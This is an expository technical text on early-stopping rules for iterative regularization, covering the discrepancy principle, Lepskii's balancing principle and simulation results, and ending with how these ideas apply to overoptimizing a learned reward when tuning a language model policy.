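An actual run has a random residual, which won't cross the threshold exactly where the average does. For truncated SVD the consequences are easy to work out. The predictions of two iterates differ only in the coordinates that one has recovered and the other hasn't, and the squared distance between them is the sum of yᵢ² over those coordinates. That is also the difference between their squared residuals. Now compare the iterate at the step where the average squared residual meets the threshold with the one where the rule actually stops. Apart from a small rounding term, their predictions are no further apart, in squared distance, than the gap between the actual and average squared residuals at the first of these steps. This gap has a standard deviation of at most

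√(2Dδ⁴ + 4δ²B),

where B is the squared prediction bias there. When B is not too large, this is of order √D·δ². Blanchard and colleagues obtain the oracle inequality

expected squared prediction error at the stop ≤ C · (smallest expected squared prediction error at any fixed step + √D·δ²),

with a constant C that doesn't depend on the solution. The threshold may differ from Dδ² by an amount of order √D·δ² without changing the form of the result. The noise needn't be exactly normal either. For Landweber iteration, the basic bound requires only that the first four moments of the errors match those of a normal distribution.

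The guarantee for the reconstruction error needs more conditions. With truncated SVD, the singular values must fall like a power of their index. The error is then within a constant factor of the best if bias and variance balance after at least about √D steps. If the singular values fall exponentially, stopping √D steps late can multiply the squared error by a factor exponential in √D, so the guarantee no longer holds.

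With Landweber iteration, bias and noise can also balance later for the prediction error than for the reconstruction error. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a solution whose only nonzero coordinate is the first, with a singular value of 1. The remaining bias is then the same for both errors, but noise from the other coordinates affects the reconstruction much more, so one should stop sooner for the reconstruction. As the noise vanishes and D grows, the ratio between the two balance points can become arbitrarily large. The residual cannot be used to correct this, since it measures bias only after A has been applied. A guarantee for individual solutions therefore has to exclude those with much more weight in the early coordinates than in the later ones. The rule still attains the best worst-case rate over the usual classes of smooth solutions, within a limited range of smoothness.

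### The √D·δ² limit

The extra term √D·δ² can be much larger than the best achievable squared prediction error. For a very smooth solution, which needs only a few coordinates, that error is a small multiple of δ², whereas the extra term is 100δ² when D = 10,000.

A better proof can't remove this limitation. Blanchard and colleagues consider two solutions that agree in the first m coordinates, one of which has an additional component further on. Suppose a stopping rule may use only the iterates computed so far and the norm of the residual. Up to step m, the iterates have the same distribution for both solutions, so the rule can distinguish them only by the residual. But noise alone makes the squared residual fluctuate by about √(2(D − m))·δ². If the extra component adds at most 0.025·√(D − m)·δ² to the squared residual, the probability of any event observable by step m differs between the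 two solutions by at most about 5 percentage points.

We can choose m large enough that the average squared noise error at step m is at least 200 times the rule's expected squared error for the first solution. The rule must then stop by step m at least 10% of the time, because continuing past m more than 90% of the time would give it a larger expected error than it has. For the second solution, it therefore stops by step m at least 5% of the time, without recovering the extra component. Its expected squared reconstruction error is then at least 5% of the squared size of the missing component. This error can be large if the component's singular value is small, because A then shrinks even a large component so much that it barely affects the data.

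In truncated SVD, the prediction variance after m steps is mδ², so an error of √D·δ² corresponds to √D steps. If bias and variance balance well before step √D, no rule of this type can match the best error for every solution. If they balance later, the threshold Dδ² works. A rule that uses only the computed coordinates, without the residual, can't adapt to different degrees of smoothness at all, because the later coordinates might contain anything.

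The limit depends on D, which the user partly controls. Representing the data on a finer grid than the solution needs adds coordinates that are nearly pure noise, which makes the residual less informative. If D is just large enough for solutions of smoothness β_min, a residual-based rule can adapt only up to smoothness 2β_min + p + 1/2. With β_min = p = 1, the range of smoothness is 1 to 3.5.

### Smoothed residuals

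One remedy is to give less weight to the coordinates that are mostly noise. A simple way to do this is to monitor ‖Aᵀ(y − Axₖ)‖² instead of the squared residual norm. Landweber iteration already computes the vector Aᵀ(y − Axₖ) as its update. The new quantity weights each squared coordinate of the residual by λᵢ². With λᵢ = 1/√i and D = 10,000, pure noise then contributes 9.8δ² on average instead of 10,000δ², with a standard deviation of 1.8δ² instead of 141δ².

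The weights also shrink the signal, by a factor of i in coordinate i, while the fluctuations shrink by a factor of 78. In this example, smoothing therefore makes a signal easier to detect in roughly the first 77 coordinates and harder to detect beyond them. Smoothing helps with smooth solutions, where the plain residual fails, and can hurt with rough ones. Blanchard and colleagues credit this kind of residual to Blanchard and Mathé and to Lu and Mathé, who introduced it because the plain residual grows without limit as D increases.

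### Stopping late and then choosing

The other remedy keeps the plain residual, even though it can't find an early optimum. For truncated SVD, Blanchard and colleagues always compute the first m₀ iterates, with m₀ somewhat larger than √D. If the squared residual is still above Dδ² at that point, they continue iterating until it falls to that threshold. If it is already below, the best iterate may be an earlier one, so a second step chooses among those already computed.

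The second step can use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score for comparing fitted models. Here it chooses the m that minimizes

−Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ² + 2δ² Σ 1/λᵢ²,

with both sums over the first m coordinates. On average yᵢ²/λᵢ² is xᵢ² + δ²/λᵢ², so the average score is the expected squared reconstruction error minus ‖x‖². As ‖x‖² is the same for every m, the lowest score points to the lowest error. This comparison never involves the noise in the thousands of coordinates after m₀, which is what makes the residual unreliable.

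The two steps don't interfere because whether the iteration continues beyond m₀ depends only on the coordinates after m₀, while the iterates up to m₀ depend only on the earlier coordinates. For power-law singular values, the combined method satisfies a full oracle inequality, which means its error matches that of the best iterate in the run, up to a constant factor and an additional δ².

Blanchard and colleagues ran simulations on three solutions of different smoothness, with 1,000 noise samples for each, using λᵢ = 1/√i, δ = 0.01 and D = 10,000. They set m₀ to 329 so that pure noise would make the iteration continue about 1% of the time.

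| Solution | Best number of steps | Runs that needed the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Very smooth | 43 | 994 of 1,000 |
| Smooth | 504 | about half |
| Rough | 1,331 | none |

Without the second step and with no minimum number of steps, the residual rule came close to the best possible error for the smooth and rough solutions. For the very smooth solution, whose best stopping step is below √D = 100, the root-mean-square error was about twice the best. The second step reduced this error considerably, although the results still varied more than for the other two solutions. Applying AIC to all 10,000 iterates gave the same results for the very smooth solution, except in the six runs that had continued past m₀, but took about 30 times as long.

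In the Landweber simulations of Blanchard and colleagues, with the same singular values and noise, the error was rarely more than twice the lowest error. For the rough solution, the rule stopped after only about half the steps needed to balance the reconstruction error, but this increased the error only slightly because the error curve is fairly flat just before its minimum. Ziebell and colleagues repeated both sets of simulations with 500 noise samples each and got matching results for truncated SVD.

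The EarlyStopping package also includes a two-step method, which first stops the iteration and then uses AIC to choose among all the iterates up to that point. Its developers recommend setting the first step to stop too late rather than too early, because AIC can go back to an earlier iterate but can't choose one that hasn't been computed.

### Learning a function from samples

The same mathematics covers a central problem in machine learning, estimating a function f from n noisy observations yⱼ = f(tⱼ) + noise with standard deviation σ. In kernel regression the user chooses a function K(s, t), the kernel, that measures how similar two inputs are, and the estimate is a weighted sum of similarities to the observed inputs. Let K also stand for the n × n matrix of similarities among those inputs, and Fₖ for the estimate's values at them after k steps. Gradient descent on the average squared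 misfit gives

Fₖ₊₁ = Fₖ + (K/n)(y − Fₖ).

Along an eigenvector of K/n with eigenvalue μᵢ, the fitted value after k steps is [1 − (1 − μᵢ)ᵏ]yᵢ. The term in brackets is the Landweber filter factor with μᵢ in place of λᵢ². Here A maps a function to its values at the observed inputs, and D is n. The threshold Dδ² becomes nσ², so the rule stops when the mean squared residual falls to σ².

Regression is easier in one respect, because it does not require inverting A. The goal is usually to predict f, and the residual tracks the prediction error at the observed inputs. Extending a guarantee to new inputs requires a further argument.

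Early results on this problem fixed the number of steps in advance. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto did this for gradient descent, using prior knowledge of the smoothness of f. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu calculate the stopping step from the inputs, assuming that f has norm at most 1 in the kernel's function space. Under that assumption, the average squared bias after k steps is at most 1/(2ek), where e ≈ 2.718, and the variance follows from σ and the eigenvalues of K/n. One can therefore balance the two before seeing any yⱼ. However, such a rule cannot adapt to an f that is much smoother than the assumption requires.

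Celisse and Wahl (2021) study the discrepancy principle for kernel methods, using the observed residual in place of an assumption about smoothness. The √D·δ² limit applies here too. Divided by n, it becomes an average squared error of about σ²/√n, or 0.01σ² for n = 10,000. Whether this matters depends on how hard the problem is. If f is only known not to change too steeply, the best achievable squared error with p input variables is of order n^(−2/(p+2)). For one variable that is n^(−2/3), which is smaller than n^(−1/2), so the limit reduces accuracy. For two or more variables, the best achievable error is at least of order n^(−1/2), so the limit does no harm. Celisse and Wahl also analyse smoothed residuals, which extend the rule to some of the cases with faster rates.

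### Conjugate gradients, regression trees and boosting

Ziebell and colleagues survey recent extensions to other iterative methods. Conjugate gradients usually need far fewer steps than Landweber iteration, but each step depends on the data in a complicated nonlinear way, so bias and variance no longer separate neatly. Hucker and Reiß (2025) still proved a bound on the prediction error with the same √D·δ² term. For the reconstruction error, they proved the optimal rate over a range of smoothness but no comparable oracle inequality.

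Regression trees divide the input space into boxes and predict the average observation in each box. Growing the tree by one level splits every box that still contains more than one observation, so a single step can take the fit from too coarse to too fine. Miftachov and Reiß (2025) therefore interpolate between successive levels and stop when the mean squared residual reaches σ². Ziebell and colleagues replicated their simulations with 1,000 observations and 30 input variables, only four of which affected the outcome. In the median run, the lowest error was about 90% of the error at the stop. Interpolation improved the results.

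Boosting builds up a linear model by adding one variable at a time, and works even if there are more candidate variables than observations. For this method Kück and colleagues (2023) found a rule that doesn't require the noise level. It stops when the next variable would reduce the squared residual by less than the fraction

4K · ln(2p/α)/n,

where p is the number of candidate variables, α is the permitted probability of failure and K is here a constant set by the user. With n = p = 1,000, α = 0.05 and K = 1.2, the fraction is about 5%. Near the right stopping point the mean squared residual is itself close to σ², so a fixed percentage of it can stand in for the noise that one more variable would add. In the package's simulations with six signals, neither this rule nor the discrepancy principle was better throughout. Both tended to stop late on four of the signals, where a second step with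 AIC helped, and early on the other two, where it couldn't.

### Estimating the noise variance

Most of these rules need σ² or δ². Independent errors are usually rough enough to avoid Bakushinskii's veto, so one can often estimate their variance from the same data. In regression, two observations with almost the same input have almost the same value of f, so their difference is mostly noise, and half the average squared difference estimates σ². Miftachov and Reiß use an estimator based on this idea for regression trees, comparing each observation with its nearest neighbour.

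The relative error in the estimate of δ² should be no more than about 1/√D, which is 1% for D = 10,000, because the threshold can be off by only about √D·δ². Even the sample variance of 10,000 directly observed noise values would have a relative standard error of 1.4%. The rule therefore needs an estimate nearly as good as one computed from the noise itself, and a 10% error in the variance would obscure the differences the rule is meant to detect.

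For boosting, Stankewitz (2024) instead estimates the mean square of the errors that actually occurred, which differs from σ² by chance. The residual contains these errors, so a threshold equal to their mean square would remove the main source of the √D·δ² fluctuation. If only a few variables matter, the scaled Lasso can estimate this mean square with an error of order s·ln(p)/n, where s is the number of relevant variables. That error is often much smaller than 1/√n, and the discrepancy principle then adapts fully to the unknown s. The improvement requires a sparse model and a noise estimate computed from all the data before the iteration begins.

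### Comparison with holding out data

In practice, most people instead set aside part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and stop training when the error on the held-out part has failed to improve several times. Ziebell and colleagues note that major machine learning libraries include this method as a standard option and that many practitioners consider it the state of the art, although it has few theoretical guarantees.

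Held-out data have a statistical advantage over the residual because most of the noise cancels when two iterates are compared on the same observations. With 1,000 held-out observations, noise alone makes each iterate's mean squared error fluctuate by about 4.5% of σ². If the predictions of the two iterates differ by 0.1σ on average, the difference between their errors fluctuates by only about 0.6% of σ². The residual rule compares a single noisy number with a fixed threshold, so its noise does not cancel. Holding out data also requires no estimate of the noise level.

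Held-out observations can't be used for fitting. Some problems also have nothing suitable to hold out. A blurred photograph is a single observation, and removing some of its pixels changes the inverse problem. If observations depend on one another, the held-out part isn't an independent check. Cross-validation repeats the split so that every observation contributes to the fit, but Ziebell and colleagues point out that it requires the whole run, as AIC and Lepskii's balancing principle normally do. In one of their illustrations, more than 75% of the computation would go to iterates after the best one.

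## How does the balancing principle choose without looking at the residual?

Held-out data work well because comparing two iterates on the same observations cancels most of the noise. Lepskii's balancing principle also compares iterates with one another, but it requires a bound on the noise in each iterate rather than held-out data.

Lepskii introduced the idea in 1990 for estimating a function of unknown smoothness from noisy observations. Mathé and Pereverzev later extended it to inverse problems, and Bauer (2010), in *Applying Lepskij-Balancing in Practice*, credits them with the guarantee for worst-case noise. The estimates must be ordered from the smoothest, which contain little noise but miss detail, to the roughest, as Landweber iterates already are. If a smooth estimate differs from a rougher one by more than noise could explain, the smooth one must be missing part of the solution.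 The rule picks the smoothest estimate that agrees with every rougher one to within their noise, because there is then no evidence that going further would help.

### The rule and its proof

Let x₁, …, xₘ be the estimates and x the true solution, and suppose that for every j

‖xⱼ − x‖ ≤ φ(j) + ψ(j).

Here φ(j) bounds the bias and never increases with j, while ψ(j) bounds the noise error and never decreases. We know ψ but not φ. The rule picks the smallest k for which

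‖xₖ − xⱼ‖ ≤ 4ψ(j) for every j > k.

Some k always qualifies, because the last estimate has no later one to disagree with.

The proof follows Blanchard, Mathé and Mücke (2019), in *Lepskiĭ Principle in Supervised Learning*. It compares the chosen k with the balance point p, which is the first index where φ(p) ≤ ψ(p). Nobody can compute p, since it depends on φ, but we can show that p would pass the test. For any j > p,

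‖xₚ − xⱼ‖ ≤ ‖xₚ − x‖ + ‖x − xⱼ‖ ≤ φ(p) + ψ(p) + φ(j) + ψ(j).

Because φ(j) ≤ φ(p) ≤ ψ(p) ≤ ψ(j), each of the four terms is at most ψ(j), which gives the constant 4. Since k is the smallest index that passes, k is at most p.

If k is smaller than p, then xₖ has passed the test against xₚ, so the two are at most 4ψ(p) apart. The error of xₚ itself is at most φ(p) + ψ(p), which is at most 2ψ(p). Adding these gives

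‖xₖ − x‖ ≤ 6ψ(p).

The rule can thus stop before the balance point, but only at an estimate that is close to xₚ.

It remains to compare ψ(p) with the best error bound on the list. Suppose ψ grows by at most a factor q from one estimate to the next. For j ≥ p, the bound φ(j) + ψ(j) is at least ψ(p). For j < p, φ(j) is at least φ(p − 1), which exceeds ψ(p − 1), which in turn is at least ψ(p)/q. In both cases ψ(p) is at most q times the bound for xⱼ, and therefore

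‖xₖ − x‖ ≤ 6q · min over j of [φ(j) + ψ(j)].

This is an oracle inequality, but it compares the rule's error with the best error *bound*, not with the smallest actual error. The guarantee is therefore weak if ψ greatly overestimates the noise.

The list might also end before the balance point, with φ(m) still larger than ψ(m). The same argument with m in place of p gives an error of at most 6φ(m), which is within a factor of 6 of the best bound on the list. But a list this short may contain no good choice. *Parameter Choice by Fast Balancing* (2010) states that one can't strictly verify that the list is long enough without knowing the best choice. It also reports that this causes no particular problems in practice, where people usually extend the list to about the limit of machine precision.

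The proof doesn't use A or the residual, and the estimates needn't come from a linear method. The rule works for any ordered list of estimates with a known noise bound, so people have also used it to evaluate policies.

### An example with five estimates

Suppose a thermometer takes regular readings, each with an independent error of standard deviation 1°C, and we want to know the current temperature. Averaging the last n readings reduces the noise, but the average lags if the temperature is changing. In this example, the true temperature is now 20°C after rising steadily by 1/160°C per reading. We can use 3.2 standard deviations of the average, which is 3.2/√n, as the noise bound. The chance that the noise in any of the five averages below exceeds its bound is at most about 0.7%.

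| Estimate | Readings averaged | Noise bound ψ | Bias | Value | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.1 | 3.20 | 16.83 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 19.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 19.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 19.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.01 | 20.59 | 0.59 |

The user sees only the number of readings, the noise bounds and the values. Estimate 1 differs from estimate 2 by 2.32, which exceeds the limit of 4 · 0.2 = 0.8, so estimate 1 fails. Estimate 2 differs from the later estimates by 0.75, 0.60 and 1.44, which are within the limits of 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 respectively, so it passes. The rule returns estimate 2, which is 19.15 and has an error of 0.85.

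The balance point is estimate 3, where the bias first drops below the noise bound, so the guarantee limits the error to at most 6 · 0.4 = 2.4. The rule stopped one estimate too early because the constant 4 is large. With a constant of 1, estimate 2 would have failed the comparison with estimate 3, and the rule would have returned 19.90.

If the temperature had been steady at 20°C, with the same errors in the readings, estimate 1 would have been 20.03 and passed every comparison. The rule therefore averages over a longer period when the temperature is steady than when it is changing, without prior information about which is the case.

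### Noise bounds for inverse problems

For Landweber iteration with worst-case noise, we can use the earlier bound and take ψ(k) = √k · δ. We only need to list the iterates after 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps. The noise bound then grows by a factor of q = √2 each time, and 6q is about 8.5.

Under a source condition with exponent ν, the bias after k steps is at most a constant times ρ · k^(−ν/2). Balancing this against the noise bound gives the same optimal rate as the discrepancy principle, again without using ν.

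For truncated SVD, the worst-case noise bound is δ/λₖ, so q depends on how fast the singular values fall. If each singular value is a tenth of the one before, q is 10 and the guarantee weakens to a factor of 60.

When the noise is random, no finite bound holds with certainty. Bauer uses the root-mean-square noise error as ψ. For truncated SVD, this is δ times the square root of the sum of 1/λᵢ² over the recovered coordinates. The actual noise error will sometimes exceed ψ, and the more comparisons the rule makes, the more likely a good estimate is to fail one by chance. The usual proofs use a higher threshold to make such failures less likely, which makes the error bound worse by a logarithmic factor.

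Bauer reports that this loss does not appear in practice and offers an explanation. In his model the solution is random too, and its coordinates typically shrink like a power of their index. An estimate far before the balance point could then pass only if it happened to agree with later ones that contain much more of the solution. The probability of this falls faster with distance from the balance point than the error grows, so premature stops add little to the average error and a fixed threshold is enough.

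He also states that two independent measurements of the same object can replace the known noise bound, with weaker constants. This makes sense for a linear method because the two estimates after k steps have the same bias, so their difference contains only noise.

### Effective dimension

In kernel regression, the noise error depends on the distribution of the inputs, which is usually unknown. Let α be the amount of regularization: the penalty weight in Tikhonov regularization, or about 1/k after k steps of gradient descent. Let μᵢ be the eigenvalues that the kernel matrix K/n would approach with unlimited data. The effective dimension is

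N(α) = Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + α).

A direction counts almost fully if μᵢ is much larger than α and hardly at all if it is much smaller. N(α) is therefore roughly the number of directions that the estimate has recovered. It takes the place of m in the prediction variance mδ² of truncated SVD, so the prediction noise is about σ√(N(α)/n). The noise in the norm of the kernel's function space, which plays the part of the reconstruction error, is at most about

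σ√(N(α)/(nα)).

For example, let μᵢ = 1/i², σ = 1 and n = 10,000. With α = 0.01, the effective dimension is about 15, and the noise bounds are 0.039 for prediction and 0.39 for reconstruction. With α = 0.0001, the effective dimension is about 157, and the bounds are 0.125 for prediction and 12.5 for reconstruction.

N(α) can be estimated from the inputs alone, without the observed outputs, by replacing the μᵢ with the eigenvalues of K/n. Mücke (2018), in *Adaptivity for Regularized Kernel Methods by Lepskii's Principle*, shows that the resulting noise bound is very likely within a factor of 5 of the correct one, provided nα isn't too small. She allows for this factor by replacing the 4 in the test with 20. The 6 in the guarantee then becomes 102, because the chosen estimate can be up to 5 · 20 = 100 noise bounds away from the estimate at the balance point, which has an error of at most 2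 noise bounds. Both the test and the guarantee also contain logarithmic factors.

The method achieves the best possible rate up to a power of log log n, without prior knowledge of the function's smoothness or how fast the eigenvalues fall. In Blanchard, Mathé and Mücke's result, the extra factor is (log log n)³, which is about 11 for n = 10,000 and 18 for n = 1,000,000.

These constants suffice to prove rates but are far too large for practical use. With a failure probability of 5% and values of α spaced by factors of 2, the conditions in Blanchard, Mathé and Mücke's main theorem leave no candidates to choose from until n reaches about 24,000. The constant in the test is then more than 1,000. The user must also supply σ, or an upper bound on it, and a second number that limits how often very large errors occur. In practice one would have to choose a much smaller constant by hand, and the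 proof would not cover it.

### One choice for both errors

The best α for prediction may not be the best for reconstruction. According to Mücke, earlier versions of the principle for kernel methods ran the test once in each norm and took the smaller of the two values of α. She shows that a single test in the prediction norm, which is the easiest to work with, also gives a good α for reconstruction.

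This works because the test contains a small extra term. To compare an estimate f with a rougher estimate g, whose regularization is α, it computes

(average squared difference at the observed inputs) + α · ‖f − g‖²,

where the norm is that of the function space. The test requires the square root of this sum to be at most a constant C times √α · S(α), where S(α) is the noise bound for reconstruction. Since the sum is at least α · ‖f − g‖², any pair that passes also satisfies

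‖f − g‖ ≤ C · S(α),

which is the test in the reconstruction norm. Blanchard, Mathé and Mücke obtain oracle inequalities for both errors in this way, and for a range of norms in between.

They also explain why holding out data has no such guarantee. Held-out observations estimate the prediction error, but many values of α may give about equally good predictions while only a few give good reconstructions, as with the stopping steps in the two-coordinate example.

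### Comparison with the discrepancy principle

Jahn (2022), in *A Probabilistic Oracle Inequality and Quantification of Uncertainty*, shows that the two principles are closely related. Suppose A is the identity and the m-th estimate keeps the first m data coordinates and sets the rest to zero. For k < m, the squared distance between estimates k and m is the sum of yᵢ² from coordinate k + 1 to m, which is also the squared residual of estimate k on the first m coordinates. Lepskii's test of estimate k against estimate m is therefore a discrepancy check on those coordinates, whose noise has a typical norm of √m · δ. Jahn modifies the discrepancy principle by applying it separately for every m and keeping the largest k it selects, and he proves that in this case the modified principle selects the same estimate as Lepskii's.

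When A shrinks some coordinates, Jahn's rule still compares estimates on the data side, but the balancing principle compares them after dividing by the singular values λᵢ, so it measures the reconstruction error directly. The total noise is less predictable after this division, because a single coordinate can dominate it when the singular values fall rapidly.

Jahn gives an example with λᵢ² = e^(−i) and a true solution of zero. For any fixed constant in the test, the probability of an error of at least 1 stays above some positive number, however small δ becomes. So in theory, the constant has to increase as the noise decreases. His lower bound on this probability is about 0.7% for a constant near 1 but only about 10⁻²⁷ for a constant of 4, so the example gives no practical reason to avoid 4.

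The discrepancy principle requires the total size of the noise, while the balancing principle requires how much of that noise reaches each estimate, which depends on A. But noise in coordinates that no estimate on the list has recovered doesn't affect the balancing principle's choice. The √D · δ² limit on the residual rule for random noise doesn't apply to it either, because that limit concerns rules that must decide whether to stop before later estimates are computed.

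Sometimes there is no usable noise level. *Convergence rates in expectation for Tikhonov-type regularization of Inverse Problems* (2012) deals with Poisson data, such as photon counts, where the natural measure of misfit contains an unknown constant. The discrepancy principle therefore has no obvious threshold for how small the misfit should become. The paper uses Lepskii's rule instead because that rule needs only the distances between estimates.

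The balancing principle also takes more computation because it uses later estimates. For truncated SVD, Jahn notes that the later singular vectors are slower to compute and less accurate. Bauer limits the extra computation by comparing each estimate only with later ones whose noise bound is at most a fixed multiple of its own, which worsens only the constants.

In Bauer's random model, it is even enough to space the estimates geometrically and stop at the first one that agrees with the next. This shortcut could fail if the solution has a long run of zero coordinates before further large ones. Two neighbouring estimates inside that run would agree, so the rule would stop too soon.

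The two-coordinate example shows how sensitive the rule is to its constant. After k ≥ 1 steps, the iteration multiplies the data error by at most the larger of 1 and 10(1 − 0.99ᵏ), so ψ(k) is this factor times 0.141. With the constant 4, the rule picks step 1, where the error is 0.985. The balance point is step 54, so the rule guarantees only an error of at most 6ψ(54) = 3.55, which is more than the starting guess's actual error of 1.41.

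With a constant of 1, the balancing principle picks step 35, the same step as the discrepancy principle with τ = 1. Only the second coordinate changes after step 1, so the distance from the current iterate to the never-stopped one is the residual divided by 0.1. The noise bound for the never-stopped iterate is δ divided by 0.1, so comparing the distance with this bound is equivalent to comparing the residual with δ. However, the proof of the balancing principle doesn't cover a constant of 1.

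Jahn also compared the rules numerically on four standard test problems with 5,000 data coordinates and normally distributed noise. He used the constant 4 for balancing and τ = 1.5 for his modified discrepancy principle. He also included the residual rule with the threshold Dδ². The table shows some of the average reconstruction errors.

| Problem | δ | Best possible | Balancing | Modified discrepancy | Residual rule |
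|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second derivative | 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Backward heat equation | 10⁻⁴ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 110 |
| Backward heat equation | 10⁻⁶ | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 84 |
| Gravity | 10⁻⁶ | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.043 | 3.8 billion |

In these cases, balancing and the modified discrepancy principle both gave errors within a factor of two of the best possible. The residual rule's median stopping point was reasonable, but it stopped far too late in a substantial share of the runs. In the heat and gravity problems, the singular values fall so fast that a few extra steps ruin the answer, which explains the enormous average errors.

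Balancing tended to stop too early. On the fourth problem, with δ = 10⁻⁶, it kept 25 coordinates on average when the best choice was about 34. Jahn thinks the constant of 4 probably caused this, but he kept it because a much smaller constant made the rule less stable.

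## Is climbing a learned reward the same mathematical problem?

The discrepancy and balancing principles come from problems of the form y = Ax + noise. A learned reward is a function to maximize, with no obvious A or y. For one kind of objective, however, maximizing the reward is mathematically identical to solving a problem of that form.

### A quadratic objective

Let v be the adjustable parameters of a policy, with v = 0 for the reference policy, and suppose the policy's true value is

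J(v) = b·v − ½‖Av‖².

The first term is the benefit of moving away from the reference policy, and the second is the penalty for doing so. If the developers know A but have only an estimate of b, they optimize a proxy with the estimate in place of b.

Let x be the parameters that maximize J. Setting the gradient to zero gives b = AᵀAx. If A is invertible, we can write any estimate of b as Aᵀy, where y = Ax + e and e represents the error. Completing the square gives

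true value = ½‖Ax‖² − ½‖A(v − x)‖²,

proxy value = ½‖y‖² − ½‖y − Av‖².

The gradient of the proxy is Aᵀ(y − Av), so gradient ascent from zero with step size 1 is exactly Landweber iteration. The true loss, meaning the shortfall from the best possible true value, is half the squared prediction error. The proxy gain still available is half the squared residual.

At the true optimum x, the proxy can still rise by ½‖e‖², and all of that gain comes from the error. Under the discrepancy principle, optimization therefore stops when the remaining proxy gain is no larger than noise alone would produce. The threshold is ½δ² if δ bounds the norm of e, and ½Dδ² if e has D independent coordinates with standard deviation δ.

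The developers care about the true value, which depends only on the prediction error, so they don't need a further argument about the reconstruction error, as in regression.

In the two-coordinate example with singular values 1 and 0.1, the best possible true value is 0.505. The true value is 0.500 at step 69, the best stopping point, and 0.495 if the iteration never stops. The reconstruction error differs by a factor of ten between these two cases, but the true value differs by only 1% because it hardly depends on the second coordinate.

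The damage is much greater when the errors are equal across the coordinates of b rather than those of y. An error of 0.1 in each coordinate of b moves the proxy's optimum to (1.1, 11), where the true value is zero, so fully optimizing the proxy loses the entire gain. Dividing by the singular value turns the error of 0.1 in the second coordinate of b into an error of 1 in y. Errors in b are therefore most harmful in directions with small singular values, where moving is penalized least, and a noise threshold must account for this.

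The equivalence also requires the developers to know A. If they have to estimate A too, they need something like the generalized discrepancy principle, which allows for an uncertain operator.

### Tilting a policy towards the learned reward

A language model's value isn't a quadratic function of its parameters, so a more general description is useful. Starting from the reference policy, we multiply the probability of every response by exp(t × learned reward) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here t starts at zero and measures how hard we optimize. Aouad and colleagues use this exponential tilting as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the penalty is β per unit of KL divergence, the policy that maximizes the penalized learned reward has t = 1/β.

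As t grows, the logarithm of a response's probability changes at the rate r̂ − E[r̂], where E is the average under the current policy. Responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. The average of any quantity f therefore changes at the rate

E[f · (r̂ − E[r̂])] = Cov(f, r̂),

the covariance of f with the learned reward. If f is the learned reward itself, this is its variance, so the learned reward rises as long as the policy's responses have different scores. The true reward changes at the rate Cov(r, r̂). It can only peak where this covariance reaches zero, which is where higher-scoring responses from the current policy have stopped being better on average.

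Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* for soft best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with the score. They also state that for a broad class of methods, including best-of-n and exponential tilting, the true reward has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

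A single turning point would help with stopping, because once the true reward fell after a rise, it would never rise again. However, the theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose four possible responses have learned rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and probabilities of nearly 1, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²⁴ under the reference policy. As t increases, the policy concentrates on each response in turn. The average true reward is about 0.98 at t = 13.8, 0.02 at t = 23 and 0.99 at t = 32. For tilting and best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the average true reward among responses with a given learned reward has at most one turning point as the learned reward increases.

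### Independent errors alone give no peak

Suppose each response has D features, which are independent standard normal variables under the reference policy. The true reward is θ·φ, where φ is the feature vector and θ is the vector of true weights. The learned reward is θ̂·φ, where each estimated weight has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. Assume for now that the developers know σ.

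Tilting this policy by exp(tθ̂·φ) moves the average of the features from zero to tθ̂ and leaves their spread unchanged. The average learned reward is then t‖θ̂‖², the average true reward is tθ·θ̂, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is t²‖θ̂‖²/2.

Averaged over the errors, ‖θ̂‖² is ‖θ‖² + Dσ² and θ·θ̂ is ‖θ‖². So the true reward typically rises at a constant rate throughout the optimization, and the learned reward rises faster. If ‖θ‖² = 1 and Dσ² = 1, then by t = 10 the learned reward has risen by 20 and the true reward by 10. Half of the learned reward's gain is false, but stopping earlier would have given a lower true reward.

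In terms of KL divergence, the gain in true reward is

ρ · ‖θ‖ · √(2 · KL),

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy and ‖θ‖ is the standard deviation of the true reward. For normally distributed true rewards, Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy within a KL budget K can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations. A perfect learned reward, with ρ = 1, reaches this bound here. The errors in the example reduce ρ to about 0.71, which makes the line less steep without bending it.

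Gao and colleagues make the same point without features. If the learned reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, then the average true reward among responses with a given score increases linearly with the score. The slope is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. They conclude that such errors can't explain a fall in the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which heavy-tailed errors lead to overoptimization despite a KL penalty.

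### Charging for KL divergence

A peak does appear if moving away from the reference policy has a cost. Suppose each unit of KL divergence costs β, for instance because the policy loses abilities that the reward doesn't measure. The net true value is then

tθ·θ̂ − βt²‖θ̂‖²/2,

which is largest at t = θ·θ̂/(β‖θ̂‖²). The developers don't know θ, but they know θ̂, and θ·θ̂ equals ‖θ̂‖² minus a noise term that averages Dσ². Up to sampling error, the best stopping point is therefore

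t = (1/β)(1 − Dσ²/‖θ̂‖²),

which they can compute from the noise level. With no noise they should go all the way to 1/β, the optimum of the penalized learned reward. With more noise they should stop sooner.

This is a special case of the quadratic objective. If v is the average of the features, the net true value is θ·v − (β/2)‖v‖², so A is √β times the identity matrix. Every coordinate has the same singular value, so gradient ascent recovers them all at the same speed. Early stopping separates reliable coordinates from unreliable ones in deblurring, but here it only shortens the move.

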